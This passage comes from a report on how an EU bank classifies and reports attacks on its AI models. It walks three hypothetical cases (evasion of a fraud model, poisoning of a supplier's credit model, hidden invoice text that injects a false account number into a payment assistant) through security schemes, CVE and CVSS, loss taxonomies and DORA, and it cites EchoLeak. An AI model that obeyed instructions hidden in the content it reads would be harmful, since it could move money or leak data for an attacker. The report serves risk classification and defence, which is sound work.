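The entry's text, which CIRCL's *CWE 1427* reproduces, states that there is "often no way for the model to differentiate" malicious instructions from other text. David C makes the same point. The entry's name, however, suggests that developers could neutralise the input properly if they took more care. A bank can use the code, but the name isn't evidence that the supplier left out a standard precaution.

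In November 2026, the vulnerability database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, linked 29 flaws to CWE-1427. The true number of prompt injection flaws is probably higher, because people writing the records can choose an older code. Cisco reports that CWE has added AI-related examples to its entries for SQL injection and code injection.

The fraud case corresponds to CWE-1039, which covers automated recognition that doesn't detect or handle inputs altered to fool it. The credit case fits the CWE categories less well. CWE-1357 covers reliance on a component that isn't trustworthy enough, which describes the bank's position, but it would apply equally to a badly made spreadsheet from a supplier.

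### CVE: the specific flaw

A CVE identifier names one flaw, so that the supplier, its customers and security researchers know they are discussing the same thing. Several hundred organisations can assign identifiers, many of them software suppliers naming flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which these organisations follow, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The rules also require every record to name at least one product.

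A prompt injection flaw can meet this definition. CIRCL's record for GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, lists the affected versions as 16.0 up to 17.6.5, 17.7 up to 17.7.4, and 17.8 up to 17.8.2. A customer can compare its version with the list and install the update. Another record, CVE-2026-126767, concerns OpsTree REMS, whose chat assistant could reveal its hidden system prompt to any logged-in user who asked in the right way.

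#### Three cases under the rules

The fraud case can't have a CVE. The bank uses its own model, and assigners should not give identifiers to flaws in products that were never available to the public. Even if the bank had bought the model from a supplier, the case would not qualify, because another rule excludes the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection", unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. A fraud model is a clear example of imperfect detection.

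In the credit case, the CVE rules allow an identifier but don't require one. Assigners may treat a maliciously modified product as a vulnerability, including in cases such as backdoors and supply chain compromises. The supplier would have to sell the model publicly, and somebody would have to disclose the flaw, because the rules don't allow secret CVEs. A supplier worried about its reputation has a reason to tell its customers privately instead.

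In the assistant case, a CVE could exist if the assistant is a commercial product, but not if the bank built it for its own use. The same attack on two banks could therefore leave a public record for only one of them.

#### When every product has the same weakness

Suppose a thousand companies sell invoice assistants built on various language models, and hidden text can fool all of the assistants. The CVE rules cover products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. Each vulnerable product gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use that functionality; otherwise, all of them must share one.

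On a strict view, no one can securely let a language model read text from untrusted sources, so a thousand assistants with this weakness would share a single CVE that no supplier could close. In practice, assigners give separate identifiers to separate products. This is reasonable if "secure" includes limiting what the assistant can do after it has been fooled, and the rules recommend separate identifiers when the assigner is unsure. A CVE record is most useful when it describes something the supplier can change. For example, it could state that the payment tool accepts an account number from the model, which the supplier can fix, rather than that the model follows instructions in invoices, which is also true of competitors' products.

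#### The dispute over models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model should almost never have its own CVE. NVIDIA asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether the problem is unique to that model, so that an identifier would help people fix it. For most attacks, it answers no to both. For example, a model that misclassifies a deliberately altered input is working as its developers trained it to, and the software around it should have restricted access or detected the suspicious queries. NVIDIA compares this with SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the fault is in the application that passes it a dangerous command.

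The argument is convincing for the assistant case, where a change to the payment software would have protected the money, but less so for the fraud case. The application can't screen out the criminals' payments because each one looks like an honest payment, and the model was meant to tell them apart. The comparison with SQL injection also assumes that the problem can be completely fixed in the application.

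NVIDIA allows one exception. A CVE may be justified if someone has poisoned a model so that it contains a reproducible backdoor, because there is then a particular file to track and withdraw. The credit case might qualify, although NVIDIA thinks checking where data came from is often better.

NVIDIA considers this boundary sensible, but the security company Zafran sees it as a gap. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* points out that the traditional approach relies on a clear cause, steps to reproduce the problem, a list of affected versions and a vendor who will fix it. An AI failure may have none of these. The same prompt can produce different outputs, and the fault may lie in the model, the documents it retrieves, the tools or the settings. Zafran sells products for managing such risks, so it has a commercial interest in the gap, but its description of the difficulty fits the assistant case well.

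The CVE Program has taken a middle position. Assigners may not give or refuse an identifier solely because a product involves AI. If they can't decide, they should lean towards assigning one, and the programme must consider changing its rules if agreement develops about a new kind of problem. A working group on AI drafted a guide for companies that release AI products, covering prompt injection and harmful code in model files. According to the CVE Board (2025), the group stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in models, a view close to NVIDIA's.

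More recently, the programme has been concerned with AI tools that find flaws in ordinary software faster than people can check the reports. A July 2026 forum, for which more than 700 people registered, addressed this problem rather than flaws in AI models. In its notes, the CVE Program (2026) records support for better data but no clear consensus on how far to change the system.

Researchers who want to count AI flaws in the CVE register have to sort the records themselves. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a group of AI agents to divide the records for 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain, and attacks on AI itself.

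### CVSS: how severe the flaw is

CVSS turns a few judgements about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. A score below 4 is low, below 7 medium, below 9 high, and anything from 9 upwards critical. Many records still use version 3.1, which has a simpler formula than version 4.0. If the harm stays within the vulnerable component and there is some impact, the score is

8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI + 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

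rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. The first part measures how easy the attack is. AV is 0.85 if the attacker can work over a network, and PR is 0.85 if they need no account. AC, attack complexity, is 0.77 if low and 0.44 if high. UI is 0.85 if no other person has to take part and 0.62 if someone does. The second part measures the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, with 0.56 for a high impact, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none.

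Consider the flaw in the assistant case. The attacker works over a network without an account, and the only harm is to integrity. The remaining judgements are open to argument:

| Does the attack work reliably? | Is the harm to integrity high or low? | Does an employee have to take part? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | No | 7.5 (high) |
| Yes | High | Yes | 6.5 (medium) |
| No | High | Yes | 5.3 (medium) |
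| Yes | Low | Yes | 4.3 (medium) |
| No | Low | Yes | 3.1 (low) |

The first column, complexity, is the hardest to fill in. Under version 3.1, complexity is low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, and high if success depends on conditions they don't control. An injection that works 30% of the time falls between the two, because a single invoice will probably fail but an attacker who sends ten will very probably succeed with at least one. Version 4.0 is a little better because it has a separate entry for attacks that may need several tries, but that entry is yes or no, so it can't record the 30% success rate.

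The employee's part is also debatable. The hidden text can fool the model without any human action, but an employee has to approve the payment before money moves. Competent analysts could choose different rows, and a bank that fixes only flaws scoring 7 or more would fix the flaw in one case and leave it in the other.

Scores for real flaws depend on similar judgements. In June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant that its discoverers named EchoLeak. An attacker could email instructions to an employee, and Copilot might later read them and send company data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3, which is critical. It judged that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component, and CVSS uses a variant of its formula for such cases. Without that judgement, the score would be 8.2, which is high rather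 than critical. Microsoft rated the harm to confidentiality as high and the harm to integrity as low, so the score is a poor guide to the severity of an attack that redirects a payment.

Some organisations assess severity without using a single number. For the GitLab flaw, CIRCL also shows an assessment by CISA, the US cyber security agency. CISA uses a method called SSVC, which answers separate questions. It found no known exploitation, judged that attackers could not automate the attack, and rated the possible technical impact as total. A reader can disagree with one of these answers without recalculating the rest.

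### The three cases coded

| Scheme | Fraud case | Credit case | Assistant case |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Predictive, deployment stage, integrity violation: black-box evasion (NISTAML.025) | Predictive, training stage, integrity violation: targeted (NISTAML.024) or backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) | Generative, deployment stage, integrity violation: indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) |
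| ATLAS | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | Indirect LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051.001) |
| OWASP | ML01, input manipulation | ML02, data poisoning | LLM01, prompt injection |
| CWE | CWE-1039 | CWE-1357, loosely | CWE-1427 |
| CVE | None | Possible, if the supplier sells the model publicly and someone discloses the flaw | Possible, if the assistant is a commercial product |
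| CVSS 3.1 | None, as there is no specific flaw to score | 7.5, or 5.9 if having to know the employer's name counts as high complexity | Between 3.1 and 7.5 |

The schemes that describe attacks agree closely, and a bank could fill in those rows within a day of establishing the cause. The schemes that describe flaws give patchy results. The fraud case, which involved 4,000 bad payments, gets neither a CVE nor a score, so a bank could not record it in an incident system that requires a CVE number. Making the attack codes compulsory and the flaw codes optional would be safer.

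### What no security scheme records

ATLAS comes closest to recording a loss, through its External Harms technique. MITRE D3FEND's *External Harms* defines this as harm to the organisation, its users or the public. MITRE D3FEND's *Financial Harm* describes a subdivision that covers money lost through theft, fraud or forgery. All three cases qualify for this code (AML.T0048.000), but it has no field for an amount, so a loss of €85,000 is recorded the same way as one of €1.2 million.

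Security taxonomies also omit the business process. Card payments, consumer lending and supplier invoices have different managers and controls, but an evasion attack gets the same codes whether the model was screening payments or insurance claims. CVSS lets an organisation adjust a score if integrity is especially important for the affected system. This can move a flaw up the repair list, but the adjusted score doesn't show which process was at risk or why it mattered.

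The taxonomies also have no place to record the decisions that the model got wrong. The bank needs to know which 4,000 payments it let through, which 120 loans it granted and which draft the employee approved, because those are what it has to reverse, recover or explain to customers. If the employee had noticed the strange account number and rejected the draft, the assistant case would have the same codes but no loss.

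The bank has to add its own fields for the process, the decisions affected, the dates of the first and last wrong decisions, and the gross amount. It should fill them in even while the attack codes are provisional, since none of them depends on the codes.

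## Classifying the loss in operational risk taxonomies

Security codes describe an attack, but an operational risk team records losses. It has to put the losses of €600,000, €1.2 million and €85,000 into categories that regulators wrote for all operational losses, including those from employment disputes and flooded branches.

### The seven event types

The Basel Committee divides operational losses into seven event types, and EU law uses the same seven. The descriptions below are shortened versions of those the European Commission adopted in May 2026.

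| No. | Event type | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal fraud | Fraud involving at least one insider, including insiders who work with outsiders |
| 2 | External fraud | Fraud by outsiders without an insider's involvement |
| 3 | Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment or safety law, injury claims, discrimination against employees |
| 4 | Clients, products and business practices | Losses other than fraud from failing clients, from business practices or from a product's design |
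| 5 | Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, accidents, deliberate damage, war, terrorism |
| 6 | Business disruption and system failures | Interruptions to business and failures of systems |
| 7 | Execution, delivery and process management | Failed transactions, poor data management, problems with suppliers and other counterparties |

The event type for fraud depends on who committed it, not on the technology involved. A bank records external fraud whether outside criminals get past a clerk, a fixed rule or a trained model.

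The boundary between insiders and outsiders is less clear. The regulation describes an insider as someone with "a direct relationship to the institution" or for whom the bank is jointly liable. This can't be meant to include the bank's customers, although they fit the literal wording, because customer fraud has its own category under external fraud. A dishonest employee of the credit model's supplier is harder to classify. It seems more natural to treat that person as an outsider, unless the bank is jointly liable for the supplier's work.

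In the assistant case, the employee approved the €85,000 payment but took no part in the fraud, so the loss is still classed as external fraud. It would be internal fraud if the employee knew about the hidden text.

### The EU taxonomy and its legal status

The Basel Committee has not updated its list of event types since Basel II, its previous set of capital rules. The EBA kept the list so that banks could continue with their existing records, and added the 26 narrower categories. It started with categories that banks already used, split those that belonged to more than one event type, and merged many of the small ones based on past losses. It kept some small categories because it expected losses in them to grow. This method works best for types of loss with a long history, and data poisoning has almost no loss history.

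The EBA's list of August 2025 was a draft. In March 2026 the Commission told the EBA that it would adopt the operational risk standards with changes. In April the EBA (2026) objected to two of the changes, which it thought could make capital requirements less consistent and transparent. The law firm A&O Shearman reports in *Final technical standards on operational risk calculation and reporting under CRR3* (2026) that the final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 3 September as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1167 and took effect on 23 September. Banks should therefore classify losses by that regulation and use the EBA's report only to understand the reasons behind it.

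The Commission expects banks to supply event types for losses since 2016, but categories and attributes only from 2025, and on a voluntary or best-effort basis for that year. A rise in flagged losses over the next few years may therefore only mean that banks have started using the flags.

### Choosing a category

If several categories fit a loss, the bank must choose the most relevant. Five are plausible for a manipulated model:

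| Category | What it covers | Difficulty with a manipulated model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Fraud committed by institution's clients | Fraud by a client, alone or with others | Excludes acts "relating to" data theft or manipulation |
| 2.2 Fraud not committed by institution's clients | Fraud by anyone else outside the bank, including by using another person's identity | Has the same exclusion |
| 2.3 Data theft and manipulation | Data stolen from bank systems or maliciously manipulated in them | The manipulation may have happened somewhere else |
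| 4.8 Model methodology | Errors in the model itself, such as its design, formulae or assumptions | Belongs to event type 4, which excludes fraud |
| 7.5 Model implementation and use | A model installed incorrectly or used in the wrong context | The bank may have done neither |

#### The fraud case

If the criminals used other people's cards, the loss belongs in category 2.2. If the cardholders made the payments themselves and then denied it, the category is 2.1. Category 2.3 is a poor fit because nobody changed any data in the bank's systems.

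Losses in event type 4 must be "other than fraud", so fraudulent payments don't belong under "Model methodology", even if the model should have caught them. During the EBA's consultation, one respondent proposed a separate category for compensating victims of fraud, or else wording to cover a bank's failure to prevent fraud. The EBA refused because it thought this would add little detail, so these losses are still recorded as fraud even when the bank's own control should have stopped it.

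#### The credit case

On a strict reading, the loss in the credit case fits none of the external fraud categories, although the Commission intended the list to cover every operational loss. Categories 2.1 and 2.2 exclude it because someone manipulated data. Category 2.3 covers data manipulated "in bank systems", but this data was in the supplier's systems. The rule about choosing the most relevant category helps only when more than one fits.

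The most sensible reading is that the exclusion in 2.1 and 2.2 covers only the losses that 2.3 includes. The credit case then belongs in 2.1 if the borrowers, who are the bank's clients, took part in the fraud, and in 2.2 if someone else borrowed in their names. Another bank could reasonably choose 2.3 because data manipulation made the fraud possible, so an industry total for any one category might not include every similar case.

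#### The assistant case

On balance, category 2.3 is the better choice for this loss. It covers data manipulated "by any means", and the attacker corrupted the output of the bank's own system by causing a false account number to appear in a payment draft. However, the draft was wrong from the start, so nobody altered an existing record. If the attacker had printed the false account number on the invoice for a clerk to copy, the loss would look like ordinary invoice fraud and go in 2.2.

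The bank will probably classify the loss under 7.1, "Processing/Execution failures", which includes typing errors, until investigators find the hidden text that caused it. The event type then changes from 7 to 2.

#### If nobody meant to do it

Intent has the same effect in the credit case. Suppose the supplier discovers that a clerk mislabelled the training data by accident, and that the borrowers didn't know about the fault. The €1.2 million loss is then no longer fraud, and it probably moves from event type 2 to "Model methodology" in type 4, though the model and the loans are the same. "Data management" (7.4) is possible if the bank itself handled the data badly.

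The EBA's first draft separated intentional from accidental breaches of sanctions and money laundering rules. Banks objected that they would rarely know which had occurred, and the EBA removed the distinction. It now considers intent only where a bank can identify it objectively. Suspicion alone is a weak basis for classifying a loss as fraud, so that classification should stay provisional until the bank confirms the cause.

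Some respondents also complained that two model categories don't cover a model's whole life, which includes review, approval and ongoing management. The EBA kept the two because one department usually designs a model and another installs it. As a result, poor monitoring has no obvious category. If a bank fails to notice for a year that its credit model has become inaccurate, it has to decide whether to classify the failure as an error in the model, a misuse of it or a failed process.

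### Why a fraud loss can't carry the model risk flag

The obvious way to record the model's part in the fraud case would be an external fraud category with the "Model risk" attribute. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../* (2026) rules this out:

| Category | May it carry "Model risk"? |
|---|---|
| 4.8 Model methodology | Always |
| 7.5 Model implementation and use | Always |
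| 7.4 Data management | If the bank considers it applicable |
| Every other category, including all external fraud | Never |

If the bank classifies all three cases as external fraud, its count of model risk losses will include none of them. The count will include the accidental version of the credit case if the bank files it under 4.8. The flag therefore covers model failures that involved no fraud, but omits those that happened because someone deceived or corrupted the model.

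This restriction is partly justified, because most card fraud would count as model risk if every fraud that got past a model carried the flag. But it also excludes cases where the model was central to the fraud, so a supervisor who relies on the flag will underestimate how much banks lose through their models.

A bank that chose 4.8 just to get the flag would also have to label the loss "Legal risk – Misconduct", because the Commission requires that label for every loss in the category. In the credit case, the bank would record €1.2 million of misconduct losses even though it was the victim. The label also applies to honest mistakes in a formula, which gives banks a reason to avoid the category.

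### Cyber, cause and AI

The EBA also removed a separate category for cyber losses, left out causes, and created no attribute for AI. These choices affect how losses from manipulated models are classified.

The consultation draft put losses from cyber-attacks under external fraud and other cyber losses under IT failures. Some respondents thought banks would struggle to tell the two apart and suggested a flag instead. The EBA agreed, because cyber losses can occur under several event types. A ransom demand, a stolen customer list and a website outage can now have different categories and still count towards one cyber total. But because there is no cyber category, the total depends entirely on how the flag is defined, and a manipulation that doesn't meet the definition is left out.

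The lack of a cause field matters most in the fraud case. Suppose a second gang steals €600,000 using cards the bank failed to block because an employee forgot to update the list of stolen cards. The bank records both losses under 2.2, with the same business line and no "Model risk" flag. It needs a new model or threshold after the first loss and a better procedure after the second, but the regulatory record doesn't distinguish them.

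There are 15 attributes, of which four describe business lines. Greenwashing has its own attribute because the EBA had seen a growing number of alleged cases and wanted to monitor them. AI has no attribute, so a bank that wants to know how much it has lost through AI has to add its own flag. The adopted category definitions mention AI once, under "Model methodology", where the Commission adds that an error due to an AI component "could fall under the scope of model risk". That sentence concerns errors, so it doesn't help classify the three cases.

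### Whether evasion is a cyber-attack

The attribute "ICT risk – Cyber" covers losses from cyber-attacks as DORA defines them. In the EBA's quotation of the definition, a cyber-attack is a malicious ICT-related incident in which someone attempts one of several actions against "an asset". The table shows whether each action fits the three cases.

| Act | Fraud case | Credit case | Assistant case |
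|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy or disable the asset | No | No | No |
| Expose it | No | No | No |
| Alter it | No, the model and records are unchanged | Yes, the supplier's training data | Doubtful, as the invoice was the attacker's own |
| Steal it | Only if money counts as an asset | Only if money counts | Only if money counts |
| Gain unauthorised access to it | Not to the model or the bank's systems | Only if someone broke into the supplier's systems | No |
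| Make unauthorised use of it | Of the cards, but not of the model | Not clearly | Arguably, of the payment tool |

The credit case most easily meets the definition, which requires an asset but doesn't specify whose, so the supplier's training data qualifies. The assistant case probably meets it too. A supplier is allowed to send an invoice but not to operate the bank's payment tool, and the hidden text let the attacker operate the tool indirectly.

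Evasion fits the definition worst. If the criminals used stolen cards, they made unauthorised use of an asset, and if money is an asset, they also stole one. But the same would be true of card fraud at a bank with no fraud model. Adjusting payments to get low scores adds none of the acts on the list, because the criminals only submitted payments to the model. The definition therefore doesn't separate evasion from ordinary card fraud, whether a bank reads it broadly and flags most card fraud as cyber or reads it narrowly and leaves the fraud case out.

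To receive the flag, a loss must pass the test in the table and also involve an ICT-related incident, the same term that governs reporting under DORA. The EBA expects the flag to be consistent with any major incident that the bank reports as cybersecurity-related. The operational risk team should therefore agree on the flag with the people who decide on incident reports, and record the interpretation they used.

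When a loss is related to a provider of ICT services, the Commission requires banks to assign it both an ICT risk attribute and the "Third-party risk" attribute. This probably applies to the credit case, and to the assistant case if the bank bought the assistant as a service. The Basel Committee's list has a category for vendors and suppliers under event type 7. The EBA replaced that category with the third-party attribute, so a bank can now record both the fraud and the supplier's part in it without counting the loss twice.

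### When small losses count as one event

The annual operational risk loss is the sum of a bank's net losses, leaving out those below a minimum:

annual loss = Σ Lᵢ, for every event i with Lᵢ ≥ T

Here Lᵢ is the net loss from event i and T is the minimum, either €20,000 or €100,000. The result for the fraud case depends on how the bank groups the 4,000 payments:

| Grouping | Events | Loss per event | Total counted if T is €20,000 | Total counted if T is €100,000 |
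|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each payment separately | 4,000 | €150 | €0 | €0 |
| By card, if the criminals used 400 equally | 400 | €1,500 | €0 | €0 |
| By week, if the payments were evenly spread | 10 | €60,000 | €600,000 | €0 |
| The whole scheme | 1 | €600,000 | €600,000 | €600,000 |

The bank has to link at least 134 payments to reach the minimum loss at which any of the money counts. The credit case has the same problem, because no loan was larger than €12,000 and the average loss was €10,000. Silent compromises and evasion tend to produce many small losses, so the minimum affects them more than it affects a single large theft.

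The Commission's classification rules apply to each "loss event" but don't define when several losses form one event. The best test is whether the losses share a cause. Payments belong to the same event if the same people used the same gap in the model, even across several cards and weeks. Other frauds that the model missed during those ten weeks are not part of that event. The bank therefore needs the results of its investigation before it can calculate the loss, and it should record the evidence that links the payments.

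The EBA confirmed that banks may use the taxonomy for losses of any amount, after one respondent told it that banks often record fraud below €20,000. Recording and classifying these smaller losses is worth doing for payments that get past a fraud model, because an analyst can link only recorded losses.

A bank also leaves out of the data set any loss that it fully recovers within five working days, and after a partial recovery it counts only the remainder. Suppose the receiving bank returns €70,000 of the €85,000 in the assistant case after three days. The remaining €15,000 is below both minimums, so the event adds nothing to the annual figure even though the attack succeeded. The bank should keep its own record of the full amount.

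### The boundary with credit risk

Banks hold capital against credit risk, the risk that borrowers won't repay, separately from capital for operational risk. They calculate their credit risk capital from risk-weighted assets, which are loans and other assets adjusted for risk. To avoid double counting, banks leave losses already included in this calculation out of their operational loss data.

The Commission's "Credit risk" attribute covers operational losses on loans that are not in the credit risk calculation. Its examples include fraud by the client, fraud through identity theft, and contracts the bank can't enforce. The examples don't include poisoning a supplier's model, but the list is not exhaustive, and the credit case is a fraud on loans.

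The bank first booked the missing repayments as bad debts, so it may have included all €1.2 million in its credit risk figures before it discovered the poisoning. In that case, the largest of the three losses never enters the operational risk data. If the bank hasn't included the €1.2 million in credit risk, or later moves it out, it records the amount as external fraud with the "Credit risk" attribute. Identical events at two banks can therefore look very different in the data.

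This is probably common with loan fraud. Some respondents told the EBA that banks already treat such fraud as credit risk in most cases, whether the borrower or an impostor commits it. They warned that dropping these events from operational loss data would weaken risk management. The EBA simplified the fraud categories in response, but that doesn't address the concern. A bank can solve the problem internally by keeping an operational risk record of the event, marking the loss as "counted in credit risk" and linking the record to the loans. Without that record, the people who manage the bank's models may never learn that one of them caused a €1.2 million loss.

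### The three cases classified

| | Fraud case | Credit case | Assistant case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event type | External fraud | External fraud | External fraud |
| Category | 2.2, if the criminals weren't the cardholders | 2.1 if the borrowers took part, 2.2 if someone used their identities | 2.3, though 2.2 is arguable |
| "Model risk" | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| "ICT risk – Cyber" | Doubtful | Yes, if the event is an ICT-related incident | Probably, on the same condition |
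| "Third-party risk" | No, if the bank built the model | Yes | If a supplier provides the assistant |
| "Credit risk" | No | Yes, unless already in the credit risk calculation | No |
| Business line | Retail | Retail | The line that the payment was for |
| Counted in the annual loss | Only if the bank links the payments | Only if the bank links the loans and hasn't counted them as credit risk | If the minimum is €20,000 and most of the money isn't quickly recovered |

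Banks must assign each loss to at least one business line. A March 2026 draft from the Commission assigned losses on a bank's own payments to the business line affected, which would fit the assistant case if the invoice was for the bank itself.

### The ORX alternative

ORX, the loss-data association, has its own reference taxonomy of events, with 16 top-level risks instead of Basel's seven. Model risk, information security, third parties and data management are separate top-level risks, as is external fraud. ORX also uses risk flags for themes that span several categories.

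ORX's headings are closer to how banks organise their risk teams, but they make it harder to choose a single category. The credit case could go under at least four of them. For manipulated models, the main advantage of ORX's taxonomy is that it is voluntary, so a bank can combine "external fraud" with its own model flag. EU law prevents this in the regulatory record. An EU bank could use ORX's headings internally and keep a table that converts each loss to the required EU category. It should convert from ORX to EU categories, rather than the reverse, because the EU categories don't preserve the information about the model.

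### Whether the labels matter

A sceptic could object that none of this affects how much capital an EU bank must hold. Under the Basel Committee's standard, capital for operational risk is a business indicator component (B), which depends on the bank's size, multiplied by a factor for past losses:

capital = B × ln(e − 1 + (L / B)^0.8)

Here L is 15 times the average annual loss over ten years, ln is the natural logarithm, and e is about 2.718. When L equals B, the factor is 1. If both are €100 million and the bank then records the €1.2 million loss from the credit case, the ten-year average rises by €120,000. This raises L by €1.8 million and the capital requirement by about €530,000.

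The EU has fixed the factor at 1, so the same loss adds nothing through it. Losses still have a small effect through the business indicator, because the Commission requires banks to include them in operating expenses, however they appear in the accounts. The €600,000 from the fraud case would add €200,000 to a three-year average and, at the lowest rate of 12%, €24,000 to the capital requirement. This applies only if the bank's other operating expenses exceed its other operating income, because only the larger of the two counts. The amount would be the same in any of the 26 categories.

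The objection is therefore right about capital, but the data has other uses. The EBA notes that banks must be able to sort their past losses by event type when a supervisor asks. They also report on operational risk in a uniform format, under rules described in A&O Shearman's *Regulation amending CRR ITS on operational risk supervisory reporting of institutions* (2025). The EBA is consulting on further standards for managing operational risk. According to A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on RTS on operational risk management framework*, these would cover loss data, taxonomy, validation and audit, with less detail required from smaller banks.

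Labels also influence what a bank fixes. If it files five losses like the fraud case as card fraud, its managers may hire more investigators without fixing the model. The bank later uses the same records in scenario estimates of what a future event could cost, so a missing label can make a model look safer than it is. The required labels can't link an external fraud to a model, so the bank needs an additional field, "model manipulated", with the model's name and version. It should fill in this field for every loss, regardless of category.

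## Deciding whether the failure is a reportable incident

An EU bank may have to notify its supervisor about a manipulated model within hours, long before it can decide which loss category applies. Each reporting law has its own definition of a reportable incident, thresholds and deadline, so a bank may have to report an event under one law but not another.

### DORA: whether an incident occurred

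To count as an ICT-related incident under the European Union's DORA, an event or series of linked events must compromise "the security of the network and information systems" and harm either the bank's services or the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data.

EU cyber security rules define "security" as the ability of systems to resist events that may compromise their services or the data they store, transmit or process (reproduced online by Springlex, 2024). An attacker can therefore compromise security without breaking in. In the assistant case, an invoice put a false account number into a payment draft and the bank's software failed to resist it, so the event qualifies.

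The credit case probably qualifies too, even though the tampering happened at the supplier. DORA's definition of an ICT asset covers software in the systems a financial firm uses, and the bank was using the corrupted model when it made the loans.

The fraud case is the hardest. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets the detailed criteria, describes a loss of integrity as an unauthorised modification that makes data inaccurate or incomplete, but the criminals modified nothing. A loss of authenticity means that the source of the data is no longer trustworthy. That could describe the payments made with stolen cards, but it would also describe all other stolen-card fraud.

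Banks must also consider a second kind of incident, the "operational or security payment-related incident". This category applies "whether ICT-related or not", so it doesn't require a compromise of a system's security. The event must still harm payment data or payment services, so the problem of authenticity remains. A bank that wants to include the fraud case but not all card fraud could limit the category to linked payments that exploit the same control gap. DORA doesn't contain that test, so the bank should write it into its own policy and apply it consistently.

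Since firms must record even minor incidents, it is safer to record an uncertain event and note the doubt than to leave it out.

### DORA: when an incident is major

To be major, and therefore reportable, an incident must first have affected critical services. The Commission considers this condition met if the incident affected systems that support a critical or important function, affected a financial service that needs authorisation or supervision, or involved someone gaining malicious and unauthorised access to the firm's systems.

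Card payments and consumer loans are supervised services. The assistant instead pays the bank's own suppliers, so the bank has to decide whether that work supports a critical or important function. DORA's definition includes functions whose "discontinued, defective or failed performance" would materially impair the firm's compliance with its legal obligations. The word "defective" covers a function that keeps running but produces wrong results.

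The incident must then meet at least two of six thresholds:

| Criterion | Threshold (any one condition is enough) | Fraud case |
|---|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | Over 10% of the service's clients, or over 100,000 of them; over 30% of its financial counterparts; over 10% of its average daily transactions by number or value; or a client or counterpart identified as especially relevant | Only at a small bank |
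| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients; a likely breach of regulatory requirements; or a likely loss of clients that materially affects the business | Probably, as cardholders will complain |
| Duration and downtime | Over 24 hours from occurrence to resolution, or over 2 hours of downtime in ICT services that support critical or important functions | Yes, ten weeks |
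| Geographical spread | An impact in two or more Member States | Depends on where the cardholders live |
| Data losses | Harm to data that affects business objectives or regulatory compliance | Doubtful |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses over €100,000, or likely to exceed it | Yes, €600,000 |

The 4,000 payments exceed a tenth of the bank's daily card payments only if it handles fewer than 40,000 a day. The fraud case meets the duration and economic thresholds either way, so it is major if it is an incident.

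Malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to data losses is enough on its own to make an incident major, even if it has cost nothing yet. The European Commission explains that such intrusions may not meet many of the ordinary criteria, despite their potentially serious consequences. The same is true of silent compromises, but the regulation has no equivalent exception for them.

#### Counting the cost

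The Commission's list of costs includes stolen assets, staff costs, compensation, legal advice and forensic work. It leaves out ordinary running costs and later improvements to the business. In the assistant case, the €85,000 payment is below the threshold, but an investigation costing more than €15,000 would take the total above it.

Firms may deduct recoveries in the operational loss data, but not from the DORA figure. If the receiving bank quickly returns €70,000, the DORA figure stays at €85,000 plus costs. An event can therefore be too small for a bank's annual loss figure but large enough to count towards a major incident.

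In the credit case, the €1.2 million fits best under assets lost to theft, because the borrowers obtained the money through a manipulated model. If a clerk had instead mislabelled the data by accident and the borrowers were honest, it is unclear whether their unpaid loans would fit any category on the list.

#### Small incidents that belong together

Minor incidents count as one major incident if at least two occurred within six months, share the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. Suppose one invoice with hidden text costs the bank €85,000 in March and another costs €40,000 in June. Together they exceed €100,000. Firms must check for such patterns every month, although the smallest are exempt.

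If the employee had rejected the false draft, the bank might have had only a minor incident, or a "significant cyber threat" if a similar attack was likely and could have serious effects. Firms must record significant cyber threats, but reporting them is voluntary.

### What the DORA form records

The European Union's report form lists six types of incident: cybersecurity-related, process failure, system failure, external event, payment-related and other. A bank can choose more than one, so it might mark the fraud case as both cybersecurity-related and payment-related.

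A cybersecurity-related report must also state the attacker's techniques. The form's list includes phishing, ransomware and supply-chain attacks, but not evasion, data poisoning or prompt injection. "Supply-chain attack" fits the credit case fairly well. The fraud and assistant cases probably need "other", with a written explanation. Stolen cards are also hard to classify, because the form's instructions exclude identity theft from "data exfiltration and manipulation" but its list of choices includes it.

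The final report allows several root causes, which is an advantage over the loss taxonomy's single category. In the credit case, the bank could select fraudulent actions, a third-party failure and poor monitoring of suppliers. None of the choices identifies a model, so the bank should put the model's name and version and the ATLAS code for the attack in the description fields. Otherwise, the supervisor will have no reliable way to find similar events later.

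The form also seems designed for short incidents. Its duration format, DD:HH:MM, has two digits for days, too few to record 14 months, which is about 426 days.

### The AI Act: serious incidents

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Under the Act, a system's provider develops it or has it developed under its own name, and the deployer uses it. In the credit case, the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

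Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that the reports go to national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider first and then the authorities.

An incident is serious if the system's malfunction, or another incident involving it, "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

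- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

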